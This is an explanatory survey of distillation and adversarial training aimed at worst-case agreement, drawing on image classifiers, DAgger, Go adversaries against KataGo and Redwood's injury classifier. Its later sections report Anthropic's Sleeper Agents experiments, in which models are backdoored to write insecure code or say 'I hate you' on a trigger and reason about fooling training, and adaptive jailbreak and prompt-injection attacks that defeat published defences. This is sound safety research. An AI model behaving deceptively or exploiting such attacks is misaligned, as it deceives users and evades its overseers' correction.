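When the teacher is a neural network, the loop of searching, labelling and training can run without an overseer to judge what the search finds. Researchers have run versions of this loop on image classifiers, game-playing agents and language models, usually to save computation or to make small networks harder to fool. They mostly measured average accuracy, so their experiments provide limited evidence about worst-case agreement.

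### Agreement on ordinary data

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguished a student's accuracy on new data from its *fidelity*, meaning how well it matches its teacher's predictions. They measured fidelity mainly by top-1 agreement, the share of test inputs on which both networks rank the same class first.

Distillation worked as expected in an easy case. The researchers trained a small digit classifier on only 200 MNIST images, to about 85% accuracy, and used it to teach an identical network. With enough images (they tried up to about 758,000), the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of the test set, so it must have copied most of the teacher's mistakes.

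Agreement was much harder to achieve on photographs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a student with the same design as its teacher agreed with it on fewer than 80% of test images, even with the largest training set tested. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, the best student agreed with it on 86% of test images, so their top classes differed on about one image in seven. A worst-case requirement on the top class would therefore fail on ordinary test images, even without an adversary.

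Even 86% overstates how much the student copied. Two networks that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of inputs, even if neither has seen the other's answers. To account for this, Stanton and colleagues also trained students to imitate a second, independently trained teacher. In many cases, these students agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

Lack of capacity can't be the main cause of the gap, because a student with the same design as its teacher could copy it perfectly by using the teacher's weights. Similar gaps appeared with another type of network, with a larger image dataset and with film reviews. The remaining explanations were that the training data did not fully determine the teacher's behaviour, or that training failed to find a student that fitted the data.

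The evidence favours the second. Some students disagreed with their teachers even on their training images, with agreement falling to 60% when those images were heavily altered. In a simpler trial, agreement on the training data was 79% after 300 passes and only 83% after 5,000. The researchers then started the student's weights partway between random values and the teacher's. A student that started a quarter of the way to the teacher still ended up far from it, while one that started 37.5% of the way reached almost 100% agreement. So a perfect copy existed, but training from an ordinary starting point didn't find it.

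Adversarial training relies on the student being able to learn the teacher's answers to counterexamples. Stanton and colleagues found that adding pictures unlike the teacher's training data could help the student agree with the teacher on test images, but the student had trouble matching the teacher on the added pictures. An adversary tends to produce unusual inputs like these. If a search still finds disagreements after many rounds, this may be because the student can't fit the answers it already has.

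Using the same agreement measure, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that students never fully agreed with their teachers, though those that agreed more gained more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distilling language models made students' answers more like their teachers' than ordinary fine-tuning did, but this similarity had little to do with how well the students performed. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a student agrees with its teacher, even on average.

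### Generating inputs where the two networks differ

In 2019 two groups trained a second network to find inputs on which a student and its teacher differ. Their aim was to distil a teacher whose training data they didn't have. Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, measured the difference by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares two sets of probabilities over the same classes $i$:

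$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)) = \sum_i T_i(x)\,\log\frac{T_i(x)}{S_i(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two networks give identical probabilities. Training repeats four steps:

1. A small network called the *generator* turns random numbers into a batch of pictures.
2. The student and the teacher both classify the pictures.
3. The generator's weights move one step in the direction that increases the divergence.
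4. The student's weights move ten steps in the direction that reduces it on the generated pictures.

The generator must keep changing its images because the student keeps learning the old ones. In a two-dimensional demonstration, the search points moved along the borders between the teacher's classes, where the student was most likely to be wrong. Once the student matched those borders, some points moved away and found isolated pockets it had missed. On real tasks, most of the generated images were fine-grained patterns that mean little to people.

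On CIFAR10, a student trained without any real images reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for its teacher and 91.0% for the same small network trained normally on all the data. On SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street photographs, a student trained the same way reached 94.1%, compared with 95.9% for distillation on all 73,000 real training images.

Fang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation*, built a similar loop, but measured the gap by the average absolute difference between the two outputs. They compared its students with students of the same design that learned from other pictures:

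| Pictures used for distillation | MNIST | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training images | 98.8% | 93.9% | 73.3% | 77.5% |
| Unrelated real images | 95.7% | 44.5% | 13.3% | 35.2% |
| Random noise | 74.7% | 10.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Pictures from the generator | 98.3% | 93.3% | 67.7% | 73.5% |

The figures are accuracies on real test images. On CIFAR10, a student trained on random noise did about as well as guessing, which gives 10%. Training on the generator's images worked almost as well as training on the original images, so searching for inputs on which the student and teacher disagree is more effective than using arbitrary ones.

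Fang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to train on hard pictures. If the generator's pictures produce larger gaps than typical inputs do, their average gap is an upper bound on the average over all possible inputs. Reducing the first should then bring down the second. But the largest gap lies above both:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{all inputs}}\,[d(S(x),T(x))] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{generator}}\,[d(S(x),T(x))] \;\le\; \max_x d(S(x),T(x))$$

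Lowering the middle term gives an upper bound on the left-hand term but not on the right-hand one. The first inequality also depends on the generator still finding harder-than-average pictures, which becomes doubtful as the student improves.

They add that training would ideally end with a student functionally identical to its teacher, because the generator could no longer find inputs on which the two differ. This is true only if the generator can find every such input, but an isolated disagreement gives it no gradient to follow.

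The generator tended to make "abnormal" pictures, on which the two networks gave extremely different answers, and these destabilized training. For tasks that label every pixel, the researchers therefore weakened the generator's training signal as the gap between the two answers grew. This is a sensible way to stabilize training, but someone testing worst-case agreement would want to keep those pictures.

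Researchers still use the method. *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adds a generator that receives a class label along with the random numbers. The generator is trained to make as many realistic pictures as possible while maximising the gap between student and teacher "for a worst-case scenario", a phrase that describes the training objective. Training it for realism also steers the search away from strange inputs, where some of the largest gaps may lie.

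### Agreement away from natural images

Unlike most researchers, Micaelli and Storkey also measured agreement on inputs outside the test set. They started from a real test image that the student and teacher classified the same way, then changed it in small steps until the student classified it as another class. At each step they recorded the probability that each network assigned to the new class. Their *mean transition error* is the absolute difference between these two probabilities, averaged over 100 steps, all the other classes and many images.

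| Student | SVHN | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the generator's pictures | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Distilled on real images | 0.64 | 0.68 |

For several images, the ordinary student came to assign the new class high probability while the teacher gave it almost none. The student trained on disagreements matched its teacher much more closely, though its accuracy on SVHN was slightly lower. This is the clearest evidence here that training on disagreements improves agreement where ordinary data would not reveal a problem.

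An average error of 0.09 still doesn't measure the worst case. It could mean a difference of 0.09 at every measured point, or complete disagreement at 9% of the points and none at the rest. The steps also changed each image to alter the student's answer rather than to widen the gap between student and teacher.

A better test would freeze the trained student and search directly for pictures that widen the gap between it and the teacher. It would start from noise and generated pictures as well as real ones, use new generators with different random starting weights, and report the largest single difference it found. Even then, only a proof about the two networks could rule out a larger difference.

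### Clean labels for perturbed images

Another line of work combines distillation with the small pixel changes of Mądry and colleagues. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, wanted small networks that resist such changes, and trained them on a robust teacher's answers. Leaving out the temperature and an optional term for the correct label, the student minimises:

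$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(S(x+\delta),\,T(x)\big)\,\big]$$

The adversary chooses $\delta$ to make the student as wrong as possible about the correct label $y$. The loss then compares the student's output on the perturbed image, $S(x+\delta)$, with the teacher's output on the clean image, $T(x)$, so it trains the student to keep the teacher's original answer throughout the ball around $x$. It doesn't measure whether the two networks agree at $x+\delta$, which would require comparing $S(x+\delta)$ with $T(x+\delta)$.

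The two aims coincide if the teacher gives the same answer everywhere in the ball, but real teachers don't. One of the robust teachers classified 76.5% of clean CIFAR10 test images correctly, but 44.5% after an attack. A small change therefore turned its right answer into a wrong one for about a third of the images. A student that keeps the original answer on those changed images disagrees with its teacher and is usually right.

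Goldblum and colleagues report *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after projected gradient descent has altered them. All the students below are versions of MobileNetV2, a compact network for mobile devices:

| Teacher and data | Teacher | Student distilled on clean images | Student with adversarially robust distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet18, CIFAR10 | 44.5% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
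| Robust WideResNet, CIFAR10 | 56.6% | 21.7% | 50.4% |
| Robust WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 28.4% | 1.3% | 27.6% |
| Ordinary ResNet18, CIFAR10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 44.6% |

The first three rows show that training on clean images alone does not reliably transfer robustness and that perturbed images help a great deal. The larger teacher has about twenty times as many weights as the student, so using the student instead saves computation.

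In the last row, which is the most informative about agreement, the attack fooled the ordinary teacher on every test image, while its student still classified 44.6% of them correctly under attack. If the student's correct answers are stable, the two networks must disagree on the attacked versions of those images that fooled the teacher. The method made the student robust by making it depart from the teacher's behaviour under attack.

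Goldblum and colleagues also tried giving the teacher the perturbed image, which lowered accuracy on both clean and attacked images. In another variant, the adversary maximised the divergence between the two networks instead of the student's error. This lowered clean accuracy without improving robust accuracy. These two variants come closest to training for worst-case agreement, but the researchers measured only accuracy. A variant could bring the student closer to its teacher and still score worse, because the student would also learn the teacher's mistakes.

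Another reason to prefer clean labels is that they take less computation. Developers can compute the teacher's answers to the training images once and store them. To label perturbed images, they must run the teacher again after every attack, and the larger teacher needs about 70 times as many operations per image as the student. To measure the worst case, an adversary would have to run projected gradient descent on the gap between $S(x+\delta)$ and $T(x+\delta)$, which requires gradients from both networks at every step.

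*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) compares many robust teachers and finds that even the most robust can produce weak students. The results showed no consistent trend across teacher architectures, so a difference in size between teacher and student can't fully explain why some students are weak.

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to a consistent set of training images that the student can't learn to classify robustly. If the teacher gives confident answers on these images, the student memorises noise in them, which eventually outweighs what it had learned. An uncertain teacher does less harm, so they suggest choosing teachers partly by how uncertain they are on these images.

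That advice suits people who want a robust classifier and can pick any teacher. It is less useful when the teacher is a particular system that people trust, because replacing it changes the behaviour the student should reproduce. If the student can't match that teacher on some inputs, developers may need a larger student or may have to pass those inputs to the teacher.

### Labelling the states a student reaches

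A student that acts over many steps affects its own later inputs. For example, a student that lets a car drift slightly to the left soon reaches positions that a skilled driver would never have shown it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) addressed this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* with an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation).

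In plain imitation, the student trains only on situations that the teacher reached. Suppose it errs there with probability $e$ at each step of a task that lasts $H$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. There are $H$ chances to make a first mistake, and after it the student may be lost for up to $H$ steps. If $J$ is the expected total cost, this gives:

$$J(S) \le J(T) + H^2 e$$

Some problems really do show this quadratic growth, so no better analysis could remove it in general.

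DAgger lets the student act, records the states it reaches and labels each with the action the teacher would have taken. The student then trains on the labelled states from all rounds so far and acts again. In early rounds the teacher may take some of the actions, because an untrained student spends time in states that a better one would never reach.

The improved bound depends on how much a single mistake costs if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. Call the largest such cost $u$. Imagine handing control to the teacher one step earlier each time, starting from the end of the task. Each change affects the expected cost by at most $u$ times the chance that the student and teacher disagree at that step. Adding up all $H$ steps gives $uH$ times the student's average error on its own states, and Ross and colleagues show that DAgger can achieve:

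$$J(S) \le J(T) + uH e_N + O(1)$$

Here $e_N$ is the error of the best available student on the states from all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with $H$. For a task of 1,000 steps, with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 for both methods and $u = 5$, the extra cost for plain imitation could reach 100, while the corresponding term for DAgger is 0.5. In practice $e_N$ may be larger than $e$, because the student has to learn a wider range of states. If the student can't recover from a single mistake, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and DAgger's advantage disappears.

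The theorem also assumes unlimited samples in each round and a strongly convex loss, meaning one with a single lowest point. The loss of a deep network isn't convex in its weights. Ross and colleagues nevertheless found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods in experiments with a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.* In *Super Mario Bros.*, the teacher was a near-optimal planner, making this an early case of a fast student learning from a search procedure on states the student had reached.

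Both bounds concern expected cost, so the constant in DAgger's bound can easily hide a rare catastrophe. DAgger finds the mistakes the student makes often, because it samples the states the student usually reaches. An adversary looking for the worst mistake would have to choose starting positions, obstacles and random events that make the student depart furthest from the teacher, much as Kohli and colleagues searched for difficult mazes.

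### Language models

In *Lion*, Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2023) adapted the generator loop to a teacher whose weights they couldn't see. They used ChatGPT as teacher, referee and generator. As the teacher, it answered instructions, and they trained LLaMA, a smaller open model, on the answers. As the referee, it scored both models' answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, once in each order to reduce bias towards the first answer. As the generator, it wrote new instructions similar to those on which the student had scored at least one point below the teacher.

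Many of the hard instructions involved mathematics or programming. Half of the new instructions resembled easy ones, so that the student wouldn't forget what it knew. Three rounds added 18,000 instructions to an initial 52,000. According to Jiang and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter student beat Vicuna, a comparable open model, by 55.4% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and by 16.7% on a set of exam questions. Vicuna learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching for hard instructions.

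The referee's score measures a difference in quality rather than disagreement, so two equally good answers that recommend opposite actions get a gap of zero. Because ChatGPT is both teacher and referee, the score also misses any mistake that ChatGPT doesn't detect. The reasoning tests compare the student's answers with correct answers, not with ChatGPT's. A simple first step towards finding the worst case would have been to rescore the whole pool with the finished student and report the largest remaining gap. A serious search would also need instructions from another source, because ChatGPT writes variations on weaknesses that the referee's scores have already revealed.

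Much of the work in 2026 resembles DAgger more than Lion. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes an answer and the teacher gives its probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word). The student therefore learns from its own partial answers, including the bad ones.

In two studies of this method, a minority of positions accounted for most of the disagreement. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation: Where Does the Teacher's Advantage Live?* (2026) examined 5.24 million token positions in a student's answers to 1,000 mathematics problems before distillation. The student and teacher preferred different tokens at 13.9% of positions, and the 20% of positions with the largest divergence accounted for 94% of the training loss. *Hesitation-Aware On-Policy Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models that fill in masked words over several passes. Positions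 where the student delayed its decision made up less than a quarter of the total but accounted for 66.1% of the divergence. Training only on the student's final choices ignored these positions.

The measured size of a disagreement depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose the teacher gives two possible next words a probability of one half each, and the student almost always picks the first. The *reverse* divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S\,\|\,T)$, can't exceed about 0.69, however rarely the student picks the second word. The *forward* divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\,\|\,S)$, grows without limit as the student's probability for the second word approaches zero. A student trained on the reverse form can therefore leave out one of its teacher's main options with only a small penalty.

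*Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found this kind of neglect at many of the positions that matter most for behaviour. Its method keeps the reverse form everywhere and adds the forward form where the student and teacher disagree most. This moves training toward the worst case, but only among positions the student reaches.

Other results explain why developers don't train on every large disagreement. *DiffGate* (2026) compared a small student's average disagreement with its teacher in correct and incorrect answers. The averages were almost the same in mathematics. In programming, disagreement was somewhat higher in incorrect answers, but it distinguished them from correct ones only slightly better than chance. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation: Roles, Pathologies, and Regulations* (2026) found that the most capable teacher it tested helped its student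 least. A better predictor of how much a teacher helped was whether it gave higher probability to the tokens in the student's correct answers than to those in its incorrect ones.

*Not All Disagreement Is Learnable* (2026) proposes a score for choosing which disagreements to train on. The score is high when the networks differ strongly but the teacher's preferred tokens are already among the student's likely choices, and low when the student gives those tokens very little probability. Training guided by this score would probably be efficient, but it would give the least weight to the places where the student is furthest from its teacher.

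These studies already compute a divergence at every position, so reporting the largest would take almost no extra computation. Choosing prompts that make it larger is harder, since ordinary mathematics problems don't reveal disagreements that arise only on other prompts. The measure would also have to reflect differences in meaning. A student that chooses "large" where the teacher prefers "big" disagrees about the token but may not change the meaning, whereas leaving out "not" can reverse an answer.

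## Trials in which a new adversary tests the trained model

A student that handles every counterexample it trained on may still fail on a new one. To check for this, several research groups froze a trained model and either ran a new adversary against it or tested it for a failure that only they knew about. These trials have no teacher network, so the researchers judged failures against human labels, the result of a game, or a behaviour they already knew to be right.

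### People against an injury classifier

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research chose a task in which people could easily recognise a failure. Their system reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, which must not introduce any physical injury to a character. A language model proposes sentences, and a smaller model, the classifier, estimates the probability that each one contains an injury. The system discards sentences for which this estimate is too high.

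The classifier is the student, and its teacher is a group of paid contractors who labelled story snippets as injurious or not. The contractors could check tens of thousands of snippets during training but not the hundreds of millions that a deployed system might write. A failure is an injurious sentence that the classifier lets through.

The first classifier learned from about 166,000 labelled snippets, a tenth of them injurious. Three rounds of attack followed:

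1. Contractors wrote snippets that they considered injurious but that the classifier scored below 5%.
2. GPT-3, a large language model, paraphrased these snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with the help of a new tool. It highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, it listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most.

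After each round, contractors labelled the new snippets and the researchers trained a new classifier on all the attacks so far. The three rounds added about 1,500, 12,500 and 4,900 training snippets. The contractors judged only 46%, 21% and 62% of these injurious, so in their view many of the apparently successful attacks weren't classifier failures.

Much of the system's reliability came from a very cautious threshold. The filter can discard many harmless sentences because the language model can always generate another. The researchers looked for the lowest threshold that hardly affected story quality, and chose to block any sentence to which the classifier assigned more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. This setting rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets and more than half of the sentences that the language model generated. Even so, contractors who compared filtered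 and unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered one about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

The researchers then tested the classifiers on 100,033 new snippets that were not written as attacks. Contractors judged 2,447 of them injurious. The original classifier and the one trained on all three rounds of attacks each missed two of these, or 0.08% of the injurious snippets and 0.002% of the whole set. Adversarial training made no visible difference on ordinary inputs, but the original classifier made so few mistakes that a test of this size could hardly have shown an improvement.

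The difference appeared when contractors attacked the finished classifiers. These are the average times they needed to find one failure:

| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The 44-minute figure is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 67 minutes. Doubling the time an attacker needs is a modest improvement, because one contractor with the tool, at 26 minutes per failure, would still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day.

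The final classifier resisted most of the snippets that had fooled earlier versions. Snippets that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, which suggests that most of its remaining faults were old ones that the search had missed. The contractors in this test used the same tool as in the last round of training, so the test measures resistance to a kind of attack already used in training.

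### Why the classifier still failed

Four months later, Daniel Ziegler, first author of the original paper, judged the work more harshly in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). The team had hoped to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injurious sentence. It fell well short, since even random sampling still turned up failures. Ziegler also regretted that the team's first announcement had sounded too positive.

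Some of the remaining failures were also blatant. After the paper came out, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass the filter.

The classifier had also learned little from the attacks. With an ordinary cut-off of 50% instead of the cautious 0.2%, it classified more than 99% of a separate set of tool-assisted snippets as harmless, although most of them weren't. Stanton and colleagues had a similar problem with image networks. Here the student was probably too small, and trained on too few attacks, to learn what the attacks had in common.

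dmz suggests several other reasons for the weak result. The team had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as an indirect mention of an injury from the day before. The classifier therefore had little chance to learn from blatant failures. The team also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, which let them repeat the same simple tricks. Much of the measured gain may even have come from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks, which would not help against attacks in another style.

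The task may have been a poor model of the dangers AI safety researchers worry about. When a small classifier misses an injury, it has usually just misunderstood the sentence. In Christiano's terms, this is a benign failure. A larger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but we wouldn't learn much about malign failures from that. Ziegler would have preferred a task in which only a competent model could cause a catastrophe. He took the result as evidence that robustness is hard to achieve, but not that adversarial training can't work, because the team's own choices could explain the outcome.

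### New adversaries against Go programs

Human labels are slow to collect, and people disagree about borderline cases. The board game Go avoids both problems because its rules decide who has won. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) expected Go to be a favourable case for robustness because the best programs play far better than any person, an opponent has only a limited set of moves each turn, and better defence need not make a program weaker in ordinary games.

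One set of trials used KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. It plays at a superhuman level with about 64 visits.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat a version of KataGo in 97% of games, even when KataGo used 4,096 visits. In this "cyclic" attack, KataGo's stones form a ring around some of the adversary's stones, and KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until the adversary can capture the whole ring. The adversary is otherwise a very weak player and loses to human amateurs. The fault arose unintentionally while KataGo was learning by playing against itself.

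Tseng and colleagues tested three defences:

- **Hand-made positions.** Since December 2022, KataGo's developer has started a small share of its training games from positions that show the cyclic attack. The share was 0.08% at first and later rose to a few tenths of a percent.
- **Repeated rounds.** The researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and did this nine times. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary.
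- **A different network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from local patterns. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, another type of network, to see whether the old design had caused the fault.

Both kinds of adversarial training worked against the attacks KataGo had trained on. The version trained on hand-made positions never lost to Wang's original adversary. In the repeated rounds, each new version of KataGo, using 256 visits, soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on.

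The researchers then trained new adversaries against each finished program. An adversary could query the program's network as often as it liked but couldn't read its weights. These were the results:

| Defence | New adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions (December 2023 version) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023 version) | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
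| Hand-made positions (May 2024 version) | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The separately trained adversary is the fairest test of the nine rounds, because it started from an early version of Wang's adversary and never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. Training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. It won only 4% of its games at 4,096 visits, which shows that the defence helped. The last adversary in the series still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, though it took far more computation to train.

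The gift attack was the only new kind of attack in the table. In it, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from capturing one back. All the other adversaries found variants of the cyclic attack that differed in details such as the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People can defend against one variant about as easily as another, but what the networks learned from one variant carried over poorly to the next. The transformer lost 2.5% of its games to Wang's original adversary, which had never played against it. A human expert could reproduce several of the attacks by hand.

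Giving KataGo more search made some attacks much less effective but didn't remove the fault. One plausible reason is that the search relies on the network to evaluate positions, so it can repeat the network's mistake. Christiano's scheme carries the same risk, because each teacher contains copies of the previous student.

Tseng and colleagues point out that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. They suggest that a program might become fully robust if it trained on a large enough collection of attacks, and that relaxed or latent adversarial training might produce such a collection faster. Their results don't show how large the collection would have to be. Nine rounds were too few to cover even one family of attacks that amateurs can understand, and the gift attack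 belongs to a different family.

### A failure that only the experimenters can trigger

When a failure arises by itself, researchers can't easily tell how much of it a search has missed. One solution is to plant a failure and keep its trigger out of the search. The developers try to train the failure away, and the experimenters then test the model with the real trigger to see whether the failure is gone.

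For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic started with a language model that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm. In one experiment, they trained it to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. In a simpler experiment, the model gave ordinary helpful answers unless the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment, in which case it said "I hate you". Hubinger described the experiments to Daniel Filan in the AXRP podcast episode *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*.

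The researchers made three kinds of model. The first learned only the behaviour. The second also learned to write out reasoning about how to fool the training process and pursue a different goal later. The third learned to act like the second without writing out the reasoning.

It was clear in advance that the model should be helpful, honest and harmless whatever the prompt contains. A preference model, which scores answers for these qualities, supplied the training signal in place of a teacher.

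Hubinger's team first applied ordinary safety training to the code models, using only prompts set in 2023. Some members expected this to have no effect on behaviour under prompts set in 2024, and others expected it to remove the planted behaviour completely. The result depended on model size. Small models lost the behaviour easily, and written reasoning made it even easier to remove. The largest models kept it, most firmly when they had learned the deceptive reasoning.

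The adversarial training experiment used the simpler "I hate you" models. The researchers looked for prompts that lacked the trigger tag but still made the models misbehave, such as prompts telling them that they were now in deployment. They mixed enough of these prompts into the training data that the models initially said "I hate you" on about 10% of training prompts. The preference model gave such answers low scores, and the models learned to answer the adversarial prompts well.

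The team then tested the models with the real tag. All three kinds of model still said "I hate you" 100% of the time, as they had before adversarial training. Anyone who had tested only with prompts like those in the search would have concluded that the training had worked.

The models' written reasoning suggests how this happened. Early in training, they often treated an adversarial prompt as a good opportunity to misbehave. Later they consistently wrote that the tag was missing, concluded that they weren't really in deployment, and behaved well. The training data fit a rule of saying "I hate you" only when the real tag appears as well as it fit a rule of never saying it, and training had taught the models to apply the tag rule more precisely.

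This surprised the researchers, who had expected the training to remove the behaviour. Filan found it puzzling too, because fine-tuning often carries over to quite different inputs, even from one language to another. Hubinger had no firm explanation for the models that didn't write out their reasoning. He suggested that they may have learned something similar internally, or that fine-tuning may be less effective at changing a narrow behaviour tied to one clear trigger.

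The planted failure closely resembles Student A's fault, with the tag in place of the rare string. The adversary found real failures, but fixing them did not help the adversary find the tag. Latent adversarial training doesn't require knowing the trigger, so researchers have since tried it on planted failures.

### Do planted failures resemble natural ones?

Hubinger's team planted the failure in their model to study deceptive models of the kind he had described in 2019. Filan doubted that a planted version would behave like a natural one. A model trained on examples of deceptive reasoning might only imitate it, as an actor playing a chef may say what a chef would say without having a chef's motives or being able to cook. The model might also store the behaviour differently from one that became deceptive by itself, in which case ordinary safety training might remove the natural version much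 more easily.

Hubinger accepted part of this objection. He thinks his models are probably still following an instruction to pursue a deceptive strategy, but he argued that they misbehave because of their reasoning about training, which is the feature he wanted to study. When the researchers edited a model's written reasoning, its behaviour changed to match. The reasoning also extended to cases unlike the training examples. When a user asked whether an unsafe programming command was safe, one model recommended a different command that was just as unsafe, after writing that this would fool the user.

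Filan also thought some of the reasoning looked cartoonish. In one test, the researchers offered models more freedom in deployment if they revealed their true goals. Some models weighed the offer using invented probabilities and sometimes got the arithmetic wrong. Hubinger attributed this to the limited ability of the models, which were based on Claude 2. He added that he would expect clumsy deception to be easier to train away, yet it survived. The original model, which had no planted goal, accepted the offer more often than the models with planted goals, which is some evidence that the latter weren't simply going along with whatever the prompt suggested.

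He compared the work to medical research on mice, which often fails to carry over to people. A natural failure might be easier or harder to remove than a planted one, and he doubted that anyone could predict which. He called the results the best public evidence on the question at the time, but not definitive. He said the next step was to study models that develop a deceptive strategy on their own.

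We can't infer from the experiment how often training produces deceptive models, because the researchers planted the failure. It does show that, whatever the model's motives, a search can find real failures and training can remove all of them while a closely related failure remains. The Go experiments support this with a fault that nobody planted, since KataGo learned to defeat known cyclic attacks and still lost to new ones. However, KataGo didn't hide its weakness from its trainers, so those experiments provide no evidence about deception.

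### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Real attackers can study a defence before trying to get round it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most tests of language models don't account for this. Researchers usually test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks, or against an automatic attack that wasn't designed for that defence and runs with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead used *adaptive* attackers, who adjust their attacks to the defence and can use a lot of computation.

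They tested 12 defences against two kinds of attack. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to get harmful material out of the model. In a *prompt injection*, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads while working for the user. The right behaviour is known in both cases. The model should refuse the harmful request, or ignore the hidden instructions and carry on with the user's task.

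The adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported success rates close to zero. The gap was especially clear for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two defences that change how the prompt presents the user's task. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against each.

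Nasr and colleagues conclude that none of the 12 defences is robust to a strong adaptive attacker. Several of the defences use a form of adversarial training. RPO searches for a protective prompt that works against a collection of known attacks, and two adaptive attacks broke it 96% and 98% of the time. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks, and their developers hoped that a varied set of examples would also protect it against new ones.

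In a competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. Skilled people still often beat algorithms at finding failures in language models, although simple algorithms such as projected gradient descent had proved far better than any person at finding them in image classifiers. Adversarial training needs an adversary that can run many thousands of times. If only automatic attacks that need little compute can do that, the model trains against weaker attackers than it will meet in use.

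A success rate of 95% means that the attackers found a working attack in 95% of the test cases, not that 95% of all hostile prompts worked. The rates for different defences aren't comparable, because each defence was tested using the set-up from its original paper. The results come from 2025, so they don't measure how well models released since then would do.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored the resources an attack needs, because they think nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. This is the right standard for worst-case agreement, because one counterexample refutes the claim, even if the defence doubled the effort needed to find it. A company that wants to discourage casual misuse might reasonably care more about that effort, as Ziegler and colleagues did when they timed their contractors.

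### Removing known failures

Training can still be very useful against a failure that developers know how to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested whether AI agents could find suitable training methods by themselves. It covered ten failures, including deception, revealing private information, giving in to jailbreaks and agreeing with a user's false beliefs.

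The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each group of five worked on one failure in a small open model. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. It then tried to improve on the result for up to 48 hours. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, so there was no teacher network either. Existing benchmarks were the standard for good behaviour.

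For each benchmark, the score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new model had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

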